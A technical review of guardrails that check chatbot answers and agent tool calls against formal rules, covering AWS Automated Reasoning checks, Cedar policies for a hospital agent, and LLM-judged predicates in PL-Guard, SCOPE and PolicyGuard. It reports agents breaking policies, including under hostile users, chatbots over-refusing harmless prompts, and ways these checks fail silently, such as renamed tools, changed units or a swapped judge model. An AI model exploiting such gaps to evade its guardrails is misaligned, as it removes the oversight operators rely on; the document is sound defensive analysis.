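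AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* advises reviewers to trust the test results over the list of changed rules, and to discard a proposal that makes a passing test fail. That works for fixing a rule that was wrong from the start, but not for updating one when the requirement changes. When the requirement falls to 6 months, a correct proposal makes the stored test for 8 months fail, so a reviewer following this advice would discard it. The software also generates proposals aimed at passing the tests, so an outdated test could lead to an incorrect proposal. It is safer to correct the expected verdicts before running the refinement.

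The post's own walkthrough shows how little a full set of passing tests can prove. A rule set grants parental leave to anyone with at least 6 months of service, and the company wants to exclude part-time employees. One of its four tests, about a part-time employee with 8 months, fails. The software proposes two changes:

```
delete:  if monthsOfContinuousService is at least 6,
         then isEligibleForParentalLeave is true
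add:     if employmentStatus is equal to PART_TIME,
         then isEligibleForParentalLeave is false
```

All four tests now pass, and the walkthrough tells the reader to accept the change. But the deleted rule granted leave. Unless another rule covers full-time employees, the check can no longer confirm that a full-time employee of 8 months is eligible, and the result for a correct "yes" changes from Valid to Satisfiable. A better edit would have kept the rule and added the condition that the employee is not part-time. A fifth test, for a full-time employee of 8 months, would have caught the problem.

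AWS warns in the same post that refining rules to make tests pass can make them diverge from the source document. It recommends comparing fidelity reports from before and after the edit. In the walkthrough, that comparison comes after the reviewer has accepted the change but before deployment, so someone could still notice the missing rule in time.

A maintainer who chooses the wrong upload option can also leave old rules in place, because the import function merges the new document's rules with the existing ones. If the old rules deny eligibility to employees with less than 12 months of service, merging in a 6-month requirement produces a contradiction that the quality report should flag. Raising the requirement is more dangerous. Suppose the rule set contains only rules that grant eligibility, and the company raises the requirement from 6 months to 12. After a merge, an employee with 8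 months of service is still provably eligible under the old rule, and no other rule contradicts it. AWS recommends iterative refinement for revised documents and import only for new content.

Exceptions need similar care because the product, unlike Catala, does not rank its rules by priority. If the company excludes employees on probation from leave, the maintainer has to add "and not on probation" to the rule that grants it.

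### A proof between two translations

An answer the solver marks Valid is guaranteed to follow from the handbook only if the rules express the handbook correctly and the translation expresses the conversation correctly. Language models produce both the rules and the translation, and either can be wrong.

An error in the rules affects everyone to whom the rule applies, but people can look for it before deployment, while an error in translating a conversation affects one answer and usually nobody sees it. If a model translates "2 years" as `tenureMonths = 2`, the solver will correctly deduce from this that the employee is not eligible. Comparing translations from several models catches the error unless they all make the same mistake, which is more likely when the variable's description is vague.

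Even when the translation is perfect, the check does not verify that what somebody wrote is true. It accepts the employee's 18 months as stated, without checking the personnel records. It also ignores anything the rule set has no variable for. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The check may find this valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine, although it will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate.

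### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertises the checks in a launch post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). According to the refinement post, this accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when the translation is unambiguous. The figure therefore leaves out the cases in which translation is hardest.

An and colleagues tested the whole process, using rules that language models had written and nobody had corrected. They took questions and answers about 59 documents from an existing dataset and created wrong answers by removing a necessary condition, substituting a wrong one or combining contradictory ones. The test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the check should not approve, including some to questions that could not be answered from the documents. They ran each item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

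| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct approvals (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that agree | 10 | 169 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Three language models as judges, all agreeing | 30 | 366 |
| One language model as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 |

The headline result is a "soundness" of 99.4%, which means that 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A check that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, so the researchers also report the share of correct answers that the check approved, which was 14.9%. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.

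Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals by almost two-thirds, but it also cut correct approvals by nearly half. The researchers consider this a good trade for regulated industries, because a program can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. On the policies of six businesses, three rounds of automatic revision raised the share of answers the check approved from 9% to 46%. This shows that the feedback is useful, but not how many of the revised answers were right, because the only test of them was the check itself.

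People can improve the rules considerably. The researchers translated the refund policy of the airline Ryanair and then spent several person-hours correcting the result. On 62 test items, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 of 44. But there were only 18 items that the check should reject, and zero errors in 18 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 15%. The researchers had also used about two-thirds of the tests while making their corrections.

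The researchers note that real chatbots may make different mistakes from the ones they constructed. A bigger omission for maintenance is that the documents in these experiments never changed. The results measure only a first translation, not how often the product updates a rule correctly or how many outdated rules remain after an edit.

Translating English into formal logic is still an active research problem at AWS. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate English into SMT-LIB and used a solver to check whether each result was logically equivalent to a reference translation. The model was right on the first attempt for 44% of items in a standard logic dataset, and at least once in ten attempts for 55%. The best untrained small model scored 43%. These figures are not for Amazon's product,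 and the largest current models would presumably do much better. The test is still useful because it compares what the formulas mean, whereas the study of Catala translations scored how similar the code was.

### The work that remains

Two tasks that held back earlier systems now take much less work. Companies no longer need a knowledge engineer to write every rule, and the software can find the rules that belong to a changed paragraph. AWS claims that refinement replaces several rounds of expert editing with a single review. It has not published working hours to support this, but the claim is plausible for a set of 10 to 30 rules. Both the building cost B and the yearly upkeep m in the British Coal inequality should be lower.

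The company still has to notice that its source text has changed. In AWS's documented procedures, the company supplies the revised handbook. It could automate this step by having its publishing system start a refinement through the product's API whenever human resources issues a new edition. But neither a court ruling on parental leave nor an email in which a manager reinterprets "continuous service" would trigger that refinement.

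The software also cannot settle what an unclear document means. The Ryanair policy offers a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but does not specify whether a passenger who took the delayed flight still qualifies, or what happens if a family member dies on the day of travel instead of before it. Even if three models produce the same reading, only the airline can decide which reading it will honour. The check helps locate some of these problems. It returned Impossible for a passenger denied boarding, because the policy's opening refuses refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, while a later section makes an exception for denied boarding.

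Reviewing an edit takes a different skill from writing one, and people are not reliably good at it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied people reviewing changes to rules about who may use which cloud resources. On the hardest task, 39% of the reviewers' judgments were right. With a tool that computed which requests a policy allowed and summarised them in plain language, accuracy rose to 93%. Access rules differ from a leave policy, but the result suggests reviewers need to see the consequences of an edit as well as its text.

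AWS's review screen partly helps by showing the changed rules, which reviewers can read in structured English, alongside the results of the stored tests. The structured English would not have revealed the problem in the walkthrough, where both changes were easy to read but no test covered the case that went wrong. A semantic comparison would have listed full-time employees with 6 or more months of service as people whose verdict had changed.

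The customer also decides how strict the review is. In the graphical interface, a person has to click "Accept changes". Through the programming interface, the customer's own software retrieves the proposal and installs it in the draft, so a company could save time by writing a script that installs proposals whenever the tests pass. In the walkthrough, such a script would have deleted the rule that grants parental leave.

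## Guardrails for hospital and customer-service agents

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks examine what a chatbot writes. Hong and colleagues studied guardrails that check an agent's planned actions and can stop a tool call from changing a booking or a medical record.

### Benchmarks without written rules

Hong and colleagues first searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks for testing whether tool-using agents are safe and secure. They sorted these benchmarks by the rules each one gives the agent.

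| Rules given to the agent | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 61% |
| General goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" | 19 | 24% |
| Rules specific enough to check | 7 | 9% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

85% of the benchmarks have no rules or only general goals. In one of them, AgentHarm, an agent should refuse to help forge a passport, but it is never instructed to put safety ahead of the user's request. Most people would guess that it should refuse, but the right answer is harder to guess in other cases. In CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for sales agents, the agent should refuse one question about whether a sales lead is qualified, on privacy grounds, and answer another that is almost identical. Hong and colleagues hoped to write down the rules behind such expected answers, but no single rule fitted both questions.

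An unwritten rule also has no source text to amend. If the privacy rules behind CRMArenaPro changed, only its expected answers could be updated. Such a benchmark cannot be used to measure whether a rule set is out of date, because there is no current written policy to compare the rules with.

Only five benchmarks have checkable rules that apply across all their tasks, and all five test agents with a narrow job. Rules are much easier to list for an airline agent that can only use booking tools than for an agent that can browse the web and run any program.

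### Rules that code can and cannot enforce

For the next part of the study, Hong and colleagues chose two of those five benchmarks, τ²-Bench for its airline customer-service agent and CAR-bench for in-car voice assistants. They added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for hospital records and has no safety policy of its own. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules for it and an automated hazard analysis added 38 more, all without the involvement of a medical expert.

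They excluded sentences that only give information or that the agent could not act on, then judged whether a program could enforce each remaining one.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| **Total** | **126** | **93** | **74%** |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple measures, mostly checks on a tool's arguments, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the user. The other five, all from the hospital policy, depend on the order of events or on where information flows. Hong and colleagues consider 74% a cautious estimate because other engineers might find ways to enforce more. The figure would be 86% without the hospital rules, which a language model wrote.

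The remaining 26% comes to 33 requirements, 23 of them from the hospital policy. Some concern the agent's manner, such as staying neutral and not offering medical judgments. Others forbid it to make things up, such as information that came from neither the customer nor a tool. A third kind sets the order of a conversation. The airline agent, for example, must ask for the customer's details before those of the trip. A program can easily check the order of tool calls, but not the order of questions in free text. The rest need common sense, such as the ban on offering compensation unless the user "explicitly" asks.

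Engineers can redesign the agent so that symbolic guardrails can enforce some of these rules. For example, they could split a booking into two stages, each with its own agent, so that the questions about the trip cannot come first. Otherwise, the rule stays in the agent's written instructions, or a second model judges whether the agent has followed it.

That division complicates updates. Suppose the airline starts paying compensation for delays of more than three hours and wants its agent to mention this politely. The three-hour threshold belongs in the code and the request for politeness belongs in the instructions, so this one change requires two edits, possibly by different people.

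### Safety and task success

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without guardrails. The agents' instructions contained the full policy in both conditions. A language model played the user.

| Test | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Runs with a violation, guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
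| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% | 0% | Not measured | Not measured |

The method guarantees the 0% violation rates, because the guardrails reject every call that breaks a coded rule and the researchers counted violations with the same code. For the hospital agent, they coded only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. Of the remaining 11, one was already part of the benchmark and ten required medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. A hospital therefore could not infer from the 0% that its agent would follow the whole policy.

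The results on task success are more informative, because the guardrails could have made them worse. The completion rate rose in every test, although many engineers expect strict checks to stop agents from finishing their work. The gains on τ²-Bench, which has only 50 tasks, could easily be due to chance. Those on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant. However, a hospital agent that wrote its own web requests instead of using ready-made tools completed 64% of tasks without guardrails, which is not clearly worse than the 67% completed with them. The safest reading is that the guardrails did not reduce task success.

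Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because a guardrail that blocks a call returns a message with the rule the agent broke. The agent can then try something else, whereas without the message it would have finished the task wrongly.

As with Amazon's checks, this feedback would do harm if the rule were out of date, because the agent would give the customer an outdated reason. The measured violation rate would still be 0%, because the outdated code would be used to count violations.

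Keeping the policy in both the agent's instructions and the guardrail gives developers two copies to maintain. Hong and colleagues note that deleting the enforced rules from the instructions would shorten them and might help the agent follow the rest. But the agent would then learn of a deleted rule only by breaking it.

### A hospital policy in Cedar

Writing 23 guardrails by hand takes time. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to automate the work for the same hospital policy. Their system translates an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon developed.

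*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language in which each rule either permits or forbids something. A request succeeds if at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference.

One clause of the hospital policy tells the agent to retrieve only the data it needs. For observations, which are measurements such as blood pressure, the Cedar version is, in shortened form:

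```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ToolCall::get_observation", resource)
when { context.input._count > 50 };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request, and `_count` is the number of records requested. The number 50 does not come from the policy. According to a comment beside the rule, it is a heuristic, chosen because legitimate queries in the test data usually ask for ten records or fewer. If the hospital decides that 20 records are enough, a maintainer has to know that "only what's needed" is coded as 50. A tag on the rule gives the clause number, which should help, much as the source links did in the British Coal tools.

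A program first turns the tool descriptions into a schema, which lists the tools, their fields and the fields' types. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then writes the rules, and two critics check them. The "hard" critic, Cedar's own checking software, looks for syntax errors, fields missing from the schema, rules that can never have an effect and rules that conflict. Any errors go back to the model, which gets up to three more attempts. The "soft" critic consists of two smaller Gemini models, which judge whether the rules match the meaning of the policy.

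### Coverage and errors

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover "substantially more" of the policy than the 23 handwritten guardrails, but they do not say how many of the 88 requirements their rules cover. Of the 39 "forbid" rules in their appendix, 20 are tagged as coming from Hong and colleagues' program code instead of the policy. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed these from the code because the policy did not contain them. The other 19 rules come from 17 numbered clauses of the policy. A clause can contain several requirements, so 17 and 23 are not directly comparable. But about half of the automatically written rules come from the handwritten code they are supposed to improve on.

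The main evidence for wider coverage comes from Mondl and colleagues, who checked which recorded runs of the hospital agent the Cedar rules would have blocked.

| Recorded runs | Blocked, all runs | Blocked, runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, no guardrails | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, handwritten guardrails | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Hostile users, handwritten guardrails | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

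They count each blocked run as a violation that the handwritten guardrails missed. Some probably were violations. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before changing a record, and the two rules about this fired 416 times each. But none of the 300 ordinary tasks was designed to induce a violation. The rules would have stopped nearly every attempt to change a record, and a single rule forbidding all changes would have scored 86 out of 86.

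The totals also conflict with the paper's explanation of them. Mondl and colleagues write that Cedar cannot block a run in which the agent never tries to change a record. But their figures imply that it blocked 82 such runs in the second row alone, presumably through rules like the limit of 50 records.

In a replay, the agent cannot respond to a refusal by asking for the missing confirmation, so the block rate may overstate how much the rules would disrupt real use. The study did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the rules. This is a serious gap because, as Mondl and colleagues warn, developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

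The rules on urgent orders show how the system can become too strict. Doctors mark an order "stat" to have it carried out immediately, and the policy forbids the agent from marking an order "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. An earlier rule blocked every stat order, even when a doctor requested it. Mondl and colleagues found that this rule contradicted the policy and replaced it with one that blocks only unrequested urgency. However, one of the rules transcribed from the handwritten code rejects any priority other than "stat".

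Suppose a doctor asks for a routine blood test. The transcribed rule blocks the order if the agent marks it "routine", and the policy rule blocks it if the agent marks it "stat". It passes both rules only if the agent leaves the priority blank. A check for contradictions would not catch this conflict, because an urgent order satisfies both rules. The transcribed rule fired 280 times in the replay.

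### What "formally verified" covers

Mondl and colleagues describe their system's output as formally verified, and part of that claim is well founded. Amazon's engineers modelled Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved important properties of its design. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proved that several automated analyses of Cedar rules give correct answers, assuming the solver they call is correct. A rule set that passes the hard critic is well formed and free of the faults the critic looks for.

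None of these proofs involves the hospital's policy. Only the soft critic checks whether a rule expresses its clause correctly, and the output of two language models doesn't prove that it does, so the rules have been verified but not validated.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to write Cedar rules, but it first turns each requirement into a formal target that the rules must meet. In a test on 200 cases with known correct rules, it finished 197. All 197 rule sets passed every formal check, but 19 still decided some requests wrongly. In each of the 19, the target itself was wrong, and in 17 it required the rules to allow something that the correct rules forbid. The targets still helped a great deal, since the same model without this method got only 132 of the 200 cases right.

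The proofs also don't cover the facts that a rule depends on. In the hospital system, a separate program searches the user's messages for expressions such as "right away" and "hurry" to decide whether the user asked for urgency. A simple search for "urgent" would also match "this is not urgent", and Cedar would then apply a correct rule to a false fact. A maintainer who edits the list of expressions changes the guardrail's decisions without changing any Cedar rule.

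### Comparing two versions of a rule

Cedar's checking software can also compare an edited rule set with the previous version, which Amazon's review screen for handbook rules did not do. The following case adapts an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

A shop lets its agent give a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited editions. With shortened names, the rule is:

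```
permit (principal, action == Action::"BulkDiscount", resource)
when   { context.quantity >= 50 }
unless { context.products.contains("limited_edition") };
```

The manager wants stricter terms. The minimum should rise to 100 items, and resellers who order more than 200 limited-edition items worry her in particular. A maintainer edits the conditions:

```
when   { context.quantity >= 100 }
unless { context.products.contains("limited_edition")
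         && context.quantity > 200 };
```

The higher minimum restricts the discount, but the extra condition loosens it, even though it also looks like a restriction. The "unless" part describes the orders that get no discount, and the extra condition makes that group smaller. For example, a customer who orders 150 limited-edition mugs used to pay full price and now gets the discount.

To find such cases, the software turns each version into a logical formula. With q for the quantity and L for "the order includes a limited edition", the formulas and their differences are:

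```
old  =  q >= 50   and not L
new  =  q >= 100  and not (L and q > 200)

old and not new  =   50 <= q <= 99   and not L    (newly refused)
new and not old  =  100 <= q <= 200  and L        (newly allowed)
```

A solver searches for an order that fits either of the last two formulas. If it proves that neither has a solution, the two versions make the same decision about every possible order. Here both have solutions, for example an order for 73 ordinary mugs and an order for 150 limited-edition ones.

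AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four possible verdicts for each kind of request: the new version can be equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or "incomparable", meaning it allows some requests the old one refused and refuses others it allowed. The new discount rule is incomparable to the old one. If the manager expected stricter terms, she should stop at any verdict except "less permissive".

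She can't see from the verdict alone which customers are affected. The solver can supply a concrete example, but a good review screen would also show the whole range. In Torlak's tests, a typical query took less than a tenth of a second to prepare and solve, so a company could run the comparison after every edit.

Comparison also helps when an edit isn't meant to change what the rules allow. In one of AWS's examples, a developer splits a long rule for a photo-sharing app into three shorter ones. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive, because a separate ban on viewing private photos now applies to the photos' owners too.

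### When a tool changes and the policy does not

A guardrail's rules depend on the agent's tools as well as on the policy. Suppose the hospital's software supplier renames `get_observation` to `search_observations`. The 50-record limit still refers to the schema action with the old name. When a program regenerates the schema from the new tool descriptions, that action no longer exists, and Cedar's validator rejects the rule. The maintainer gets an error and fixes the name.

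Another rule in the same set forbids the agent to retrieve records without specifying a patient. In shortened form, it is:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.tool == "get_observation" &&
       context.arguments like "*\"patient_id\":null*" };
```

Here the tool's name is a text string, and any string is valid. After the renaming, the rule's condition is never true, so the rule never applies. The hospital rule set starts with a rule that permits everything the others do not forbid, so this rule would no longer block a search without a patient, and no error would appear.

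| Change to the tools | Rule that compares text | Rule that uses the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Tool renamed | Stops applying, no error | Fails the check |
| Field renamed | Often stops applying, no error | Error or warning |
| New tool reaches the same data | Does not cover it, no error | Does not cover it, no error |
| Field changes its unit | Applies the wrong limit, no error | Applies the wrong limit, no error |

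Renaming a field can also make a text rule too strict. One hospital rule blocks any new record whose text doesn't refer to a patient in a set format. If the supplier changed that format, the rule would block every new record, and staff would probably report the problem within the hour.

Skipping the schema check is risky because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error while it is deciding a request. A "forbid" rule that reads a deleted field would therefore be ignored, and the request could go through. Mondl and colleagues block the agent's action whenever the policy engine reports an error, which would guard against this if the engine reports an error when it ignores a rule.

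A new tool is harder to catch because it breaks no existing rule. If the supplier adds `get_patient_summary`, which returns recent measurements along with other data, the 50-record limit does not cover it. The hospital rule set would let the agent use the tool unless a more general rule applied. Comparing rule versions would not reveal the problem, because nobody has edited the rules.

Amazon's own service for agents has a safer default. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), and checks each tool call against Cedar rules. As AWS explains, it blocks every tool, including new ones, until a rule permits it, and removes tools that the rules would always block from the list that the agent receives. A renamed tool stops working, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. A very broad "permit" rule weakens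 the protection. In the to-do-list app that Cutler and colleagues use as an example, administrators may perform any action, which would include actions that developers add later.

A schema check cannot detect a change in a field's meaning if the field keeps its name and type, as with the shop's `purchase_date`. Suppose a refund tool counts in cents, and a rule permits refunds below 50,000, or $500. If an update makes the tool count in dollars, the same rule permits refunds below $50,000. Testing the rule alone would not reveal the mistake, but sending a real $600 refund through the whole system would.

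Rules for Amazon's service must fit a schema generated from the tools' descriptions, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. AWS says it checks the rules when somebody writes or attaches them. Tools can change at other times, so whoever updates a tool should rerun the checks.

### Tests with a single version of the policy

Hong et al. and Mondl et al. each tested their rules on only one fixed version of every policy, so their results cannot show how long an update takes, how many outdated rules a maintainer would miss, or how often an edit would break a working rule.

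It is also unclear what the automated system would do if the hospital revised one clause and reran the translation. The model might rewrite rules for clauses that had not changed. Comparing the old and new rule sets would reveal any resulting changes in decisions, but somebody would then have to review each change.

Vatsa and colleagues designed AutoCedar to avoid this problem. It records which sentence of the requirements each part of the target came from. When a reviewer corrects the interpretation of one sentence, only the parts that depend on it need a new review, and AutoCedar rechecks the resulting rules against the whole target. It can so far resume work only on the document it started with, so a maintainer has to enter an amendment as a correction to the old text. The experiments did not test such updates. In 79 of the benchmark tasks, the researchers had altered an existing policy,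 for example by adding a role, but AutoCedar wrote the rules for each task from a target the researchers supplied.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) measures how much code has to change when a rule gains new requirements. It starts with a daily limit on how much money a team's agents can transfer, then adds requirements such as a limit for each agent. This measures the effort of an edit but doesn't show whether the edited rule is correct.

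Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by amending the airline policy in τ²-Bench ten times, having people or models update the guardrails after each amendment, and counting wrong refusals as well as violations. Hong and colleagues put the cost of one benchmark run at about $80, so running the agent with both the outdated and the updated rules after each amendment would cost about $1,600, plus the labour of making the edits and correcting the expected answers.

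## Guardrails whose terms a language model interprets

Hong and colleagues could not write code for about a quarter of their requirements, including the airline's ban on offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A newer kind of guardrail covers such requirements by dividing the work. A few formal rules still decide, but a language model judges whether each predicate in them is true:

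```
block(offer_compensation)  if  not explicitly_asked(customer)
```

The program applies this rule every time. The model reads the conversation and a short description of the predicate, then judges whether "Isn't there something you can do for me?" counts as an explicit request.

### PL-Guard: facts with probabilities

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, check a chatbot's draft answers for two mistakes: helping with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. They write their rules in ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which a fact can have a probability. Their smallest policy comes down to two rules:

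```
unsafe_compliance  if  harmful_request and harmful_instructions
over_refusal       if  benign_context and refuses
```

To ground a predicate, the program prompts Microsoft's Phi-3 model with the request, the draft answer and the predicate's description, for an answer of "True" or "False". The program then takes the probabilities that the model assigns to these two words and rescales them to add up to 1. If "True" has 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the predicate's value is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

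In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refused. The model gave `refuses` a probability of 0.867 and `benign_context` 0.621. The second rule joins them:

```
P(over_refusal)  =  0.867 * 0.621  =  0.538
```

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail told the chatbot to answer the question.

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if the predicates are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the other. ProbLog assumes that separate facts are independent, but this is doubtful here because one model judges both predicates from the same text. Without that assumption, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.488 (0.867 + 0.621 − 1) to 0.621. The threshold lies inside that range, so the result in this case depended on assuming independence.

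Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Phi-3 wrote the answers in every condition, and a Qwen model graded them.

| Method | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Unsafe prompts answered (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 5 | 44 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 83 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 13 | 12 |
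| PL-Guard | 36 | 1 |

PL-Guard made more mistakes than the judge (37 against 25) but far fewer dangerous ones. The study used a single threshold, so it does not show whether a stricter judge would have done as well. Making the policies more detailed, from 4 predicates to 16, cut the unsafe answers from four to one, but going to 24 brought no further gain.

In another case, a user asked how to obtain someone else's official record. The model estimated only a 0.060 probability that the request was harmful, so the rules allowed the answer. The logic was correct, but the probability was arguably too low. Because the program stores each probability, its developers could see where the problem was, and they suggested new predicates for third-party records and the user's authorisation.

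### SCOPE: policies compiled into programs

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a policy into a Python program. Ordinary code handles whatever it can compute exactly, such as counting words, and a small language model answers narrow questions about the rest. Under one test policy, a customer-support agent should hand a conversation over to a human if, and only if, the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. One draft of the program asked whether a handover was warranted and whether the agent's last reply made one, and approved the agent's conduct if the answers matched.

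Claude Opus 4.8 writes and revises the program. It also invents cases where the program's verdict might differ from the policy's, and labels them by applying the full policy. In one case, a customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. The tracking page then shows that somebody signed for it, and the customer asks again. Under the policy, a message with "new information that changes the situation" doesn't count as a repetition. The predicate's description had narrowed this to information that changes what the customer fundamentally needs, so the program counted the message as a repetition and gave the wrong verdict.

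A predicate's description is therefore also a translation of the policy, even though it is in plain English, and it can be wrong or go out of date. The small model is not given the policy, so each description has to include the relevant definitions and exceptions. If the company redefines a term, a maintainer has to find every description that repeats the old definition.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts on the test cases. For the dashboard task, it gives the average overlap between the items the program chose and the right ones. The first four columns show results with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model.

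| Task (test cases) | Policy as prompt | Best optimised prompt | AFlow | SCOPE | GPT-5.5 reading the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a critic of fitness messages (71) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Check handovers to a human (286) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Check a research agent's plan (81) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Find the dashboard items a user means (124) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

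AFlow automatically searches for good sequences of model calls. Two other methods that split a policy into questions or rules can handle only yes-or-no tasks, and both scored lower than SCOPE on the two tasks of that type.

Compiling the policy helped the small model greatly, but GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning did better on all four tasks by reading the policy directly. The compiled programs were more consistent. When Mazza and Levi ran the dashboard task five times, 37% of GPT-5.5's verdicts changed at least once, compared with 5–7% for SCOPE programs on two open-weight models. Running a program on an inexpensive model also cost 9 to 47 times less than having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the policy.

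### PolicyGuard: questions about a contract

Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, check non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating playbook. One of their rules objects to a definition of confidential information that is too broad. Part of it, simplified, is:

```
too_broad(D)  if  covers_oral_disclosures(D)
                  and not requires_written_confirmation(D)
```

The rules are typed, so each predicate accepts only certain kinds of thing, such as a party or an action. Each predicate also has a true-or-false question, for example whether the agreement requires a written summary of anything disclosed orally. A language model answers the question from the relevant clauses and gives its evidence, and a solver then applies the rule.

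The test applied 95 guidelines to five real contracts, and the company's legal team checked all 475 decisions. The baselines were four ways of prompting GPT-4.1 with the full guideline and contract. The most accurate baseline was right 75.8% of the time, and PolicyGuard, also using GPT-4.1, was right 93.4% of the time. However, only 64 of the decisions were violations, so a program that always answered "compliant" would have scored 86.5%. (The paper puts the compliant share at roughly 70%, which does not fit its own baseline.) A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of violations found with the share of warnings that were justified. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 and the best prompt 42.9. The prompts found many of the violations, but most of their warnings were false.

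PolicyGuard also gave the same answer in all ten repeated runs for 97.0% of decisions. Its lead over a stronger model is less certain. On 40 guidelines and four contracts, PolicyGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 85.0% for Anthropic's Claude Cowork running Opus 4.6 on the raw guidelines, a difference of about three decisions in 160.

Malik and colleagues also describe how lawyers corrected individual parts of the system. One question asked whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", which the guideline did not require, so the lawyers reworded the question without changing the rule. In another case the answers were right but the formula that combined them was too broad, so they changed only the formula. Both errors were mistranslations, but an amendment to the playbook could require equally small edits. The paper cites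 frequent playbook changes as a reason to avoid methods that need labelled examples, but it does not measure how long an update takes.

### Where the vagueness goes

Older legal expert systems left vague terms to the user or used a manual to fix their meaning. The manual's rules for homes that are "hard to heat", for example, did not cover a houseboat. If a model judges `hard_to_heat` from a description such as "costs far more than an ordinary home to keep warm", it can give a sensible answer about the houseboat. Likewise, a model would accept "I want compensation" as an explicit request, although the phrase fails the exact match that Hong and colleagues proposed. The open texture moves into the predicates, where it no longer makes the rules brittle.

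This also makes some updates easier. When the shop's lawyers decide that a pre-ordered item counts as purchased on the day it ships, the person responsible for the policy can add that rule to the predicate's description without knowing how to code.

Having a language model interpret a rule's terms doesn't help when the policy's author forgot a condition, such as an exception for gifts. Somebody still has to add the condition to the rules.

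### The same rule with a different model

The disadvantage is that a rule's effect now depends on which model evaluates its predicates. Suppose an airline replaces the model behind `explicitly_asked`. The old model returned "no" for "Isn't there something you can do for me?", and the new one returns "yes". The agent starts offering vouchers to customers who would not have received them the day before, although nobody has edited the policy, the rule or the description. Verification finds no fault, and semantic comparison finds no difference because the formulas are identical. Like the error with the shop's `purchase_date` field, this one produces no warning.

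In PL-Guard, a small shift in one score can change the decision. If a new model scored `benign_context` at 0.57 instead of 0.621 for the balloon question, the product would fall to 0.494 and the refusal would stand.

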